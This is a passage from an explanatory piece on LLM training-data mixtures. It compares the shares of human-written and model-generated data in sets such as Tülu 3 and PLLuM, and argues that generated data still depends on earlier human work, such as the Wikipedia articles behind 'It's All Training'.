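*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) lists the contents of the Tülu 3 mixture. The two human-written sets in the table make up less than 2% of the mixture, although it also includes about 90,000 examples from FLAN. In *PLLuM* (2025), another 43.6% of the data comes from converted research datasets and only 7.3% from language models. The Nemotron sample is from *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which used it to train models in general conversation.

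Developers seem to choose these proportions more by the skill the data teaches than by who wrote it. For Ruyi2, Song and colleagues trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on different mixtures, fitted curves to the effect of each category of data, and used them to set the final proportions. They increased the share of math and code in the second stage of tuning. Models can generate a lot of math and code, and programs can check much of it, so choosing data by skill may favor generated data even if the developer has no preference about who writes it.

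### The human work behind generated data

The price of a generated example leaves out the human work that made the generator useful, such as writing the responses used to train text-davinci-002. The one-cent pairs in Banerjee and colleagues' experiment came from a model trained on the Tülu 3 mixture, which includes human-written examples from No Robots and OpenAssistant. The experiment's prompts also used personas from Persona Hub, which were derived from the web.

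*It's All Training* (2026) describes a newer method that starts with even more human-written material. The researchers used models to turn 58,698 Wikipedia articles into nearly 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and reasoning, then trained small models on this text from scratch, with no separate instruction tuning. The largest ordinary one, with about 600 million parameters, scored 16 to 17 percentage points higher on multiple-choice tests than two otherwise identical models trained on Wikipedia text or educational PDFs, even though those two were later instruction-tuned.

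In *It's All Training*, models wrote all the training text, but the facts came from people. Most of the source articles were on a list of important articles chosen by Wikipedia's editors, and the pipeline generated about 100 items from each passage. The result shows that generation can make human writing far more useful for training, but it doesn't show that generation can replace that writing. The paper acknowledges that, because the source was narrow, its models did poorly on benchmarks that need broad knowledge from the web.

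A developer choosing what to buy next can reasonably leave earlier human work out of the cost comparison. Others have already paid for the generator's training and for Wikipedia, so using them again adds little cost. But the developer can't tell from these prices what would happen if people stopped producing new material. A generator can't learn about a new product, law or kind of request from older data, so someone has to supply the information.
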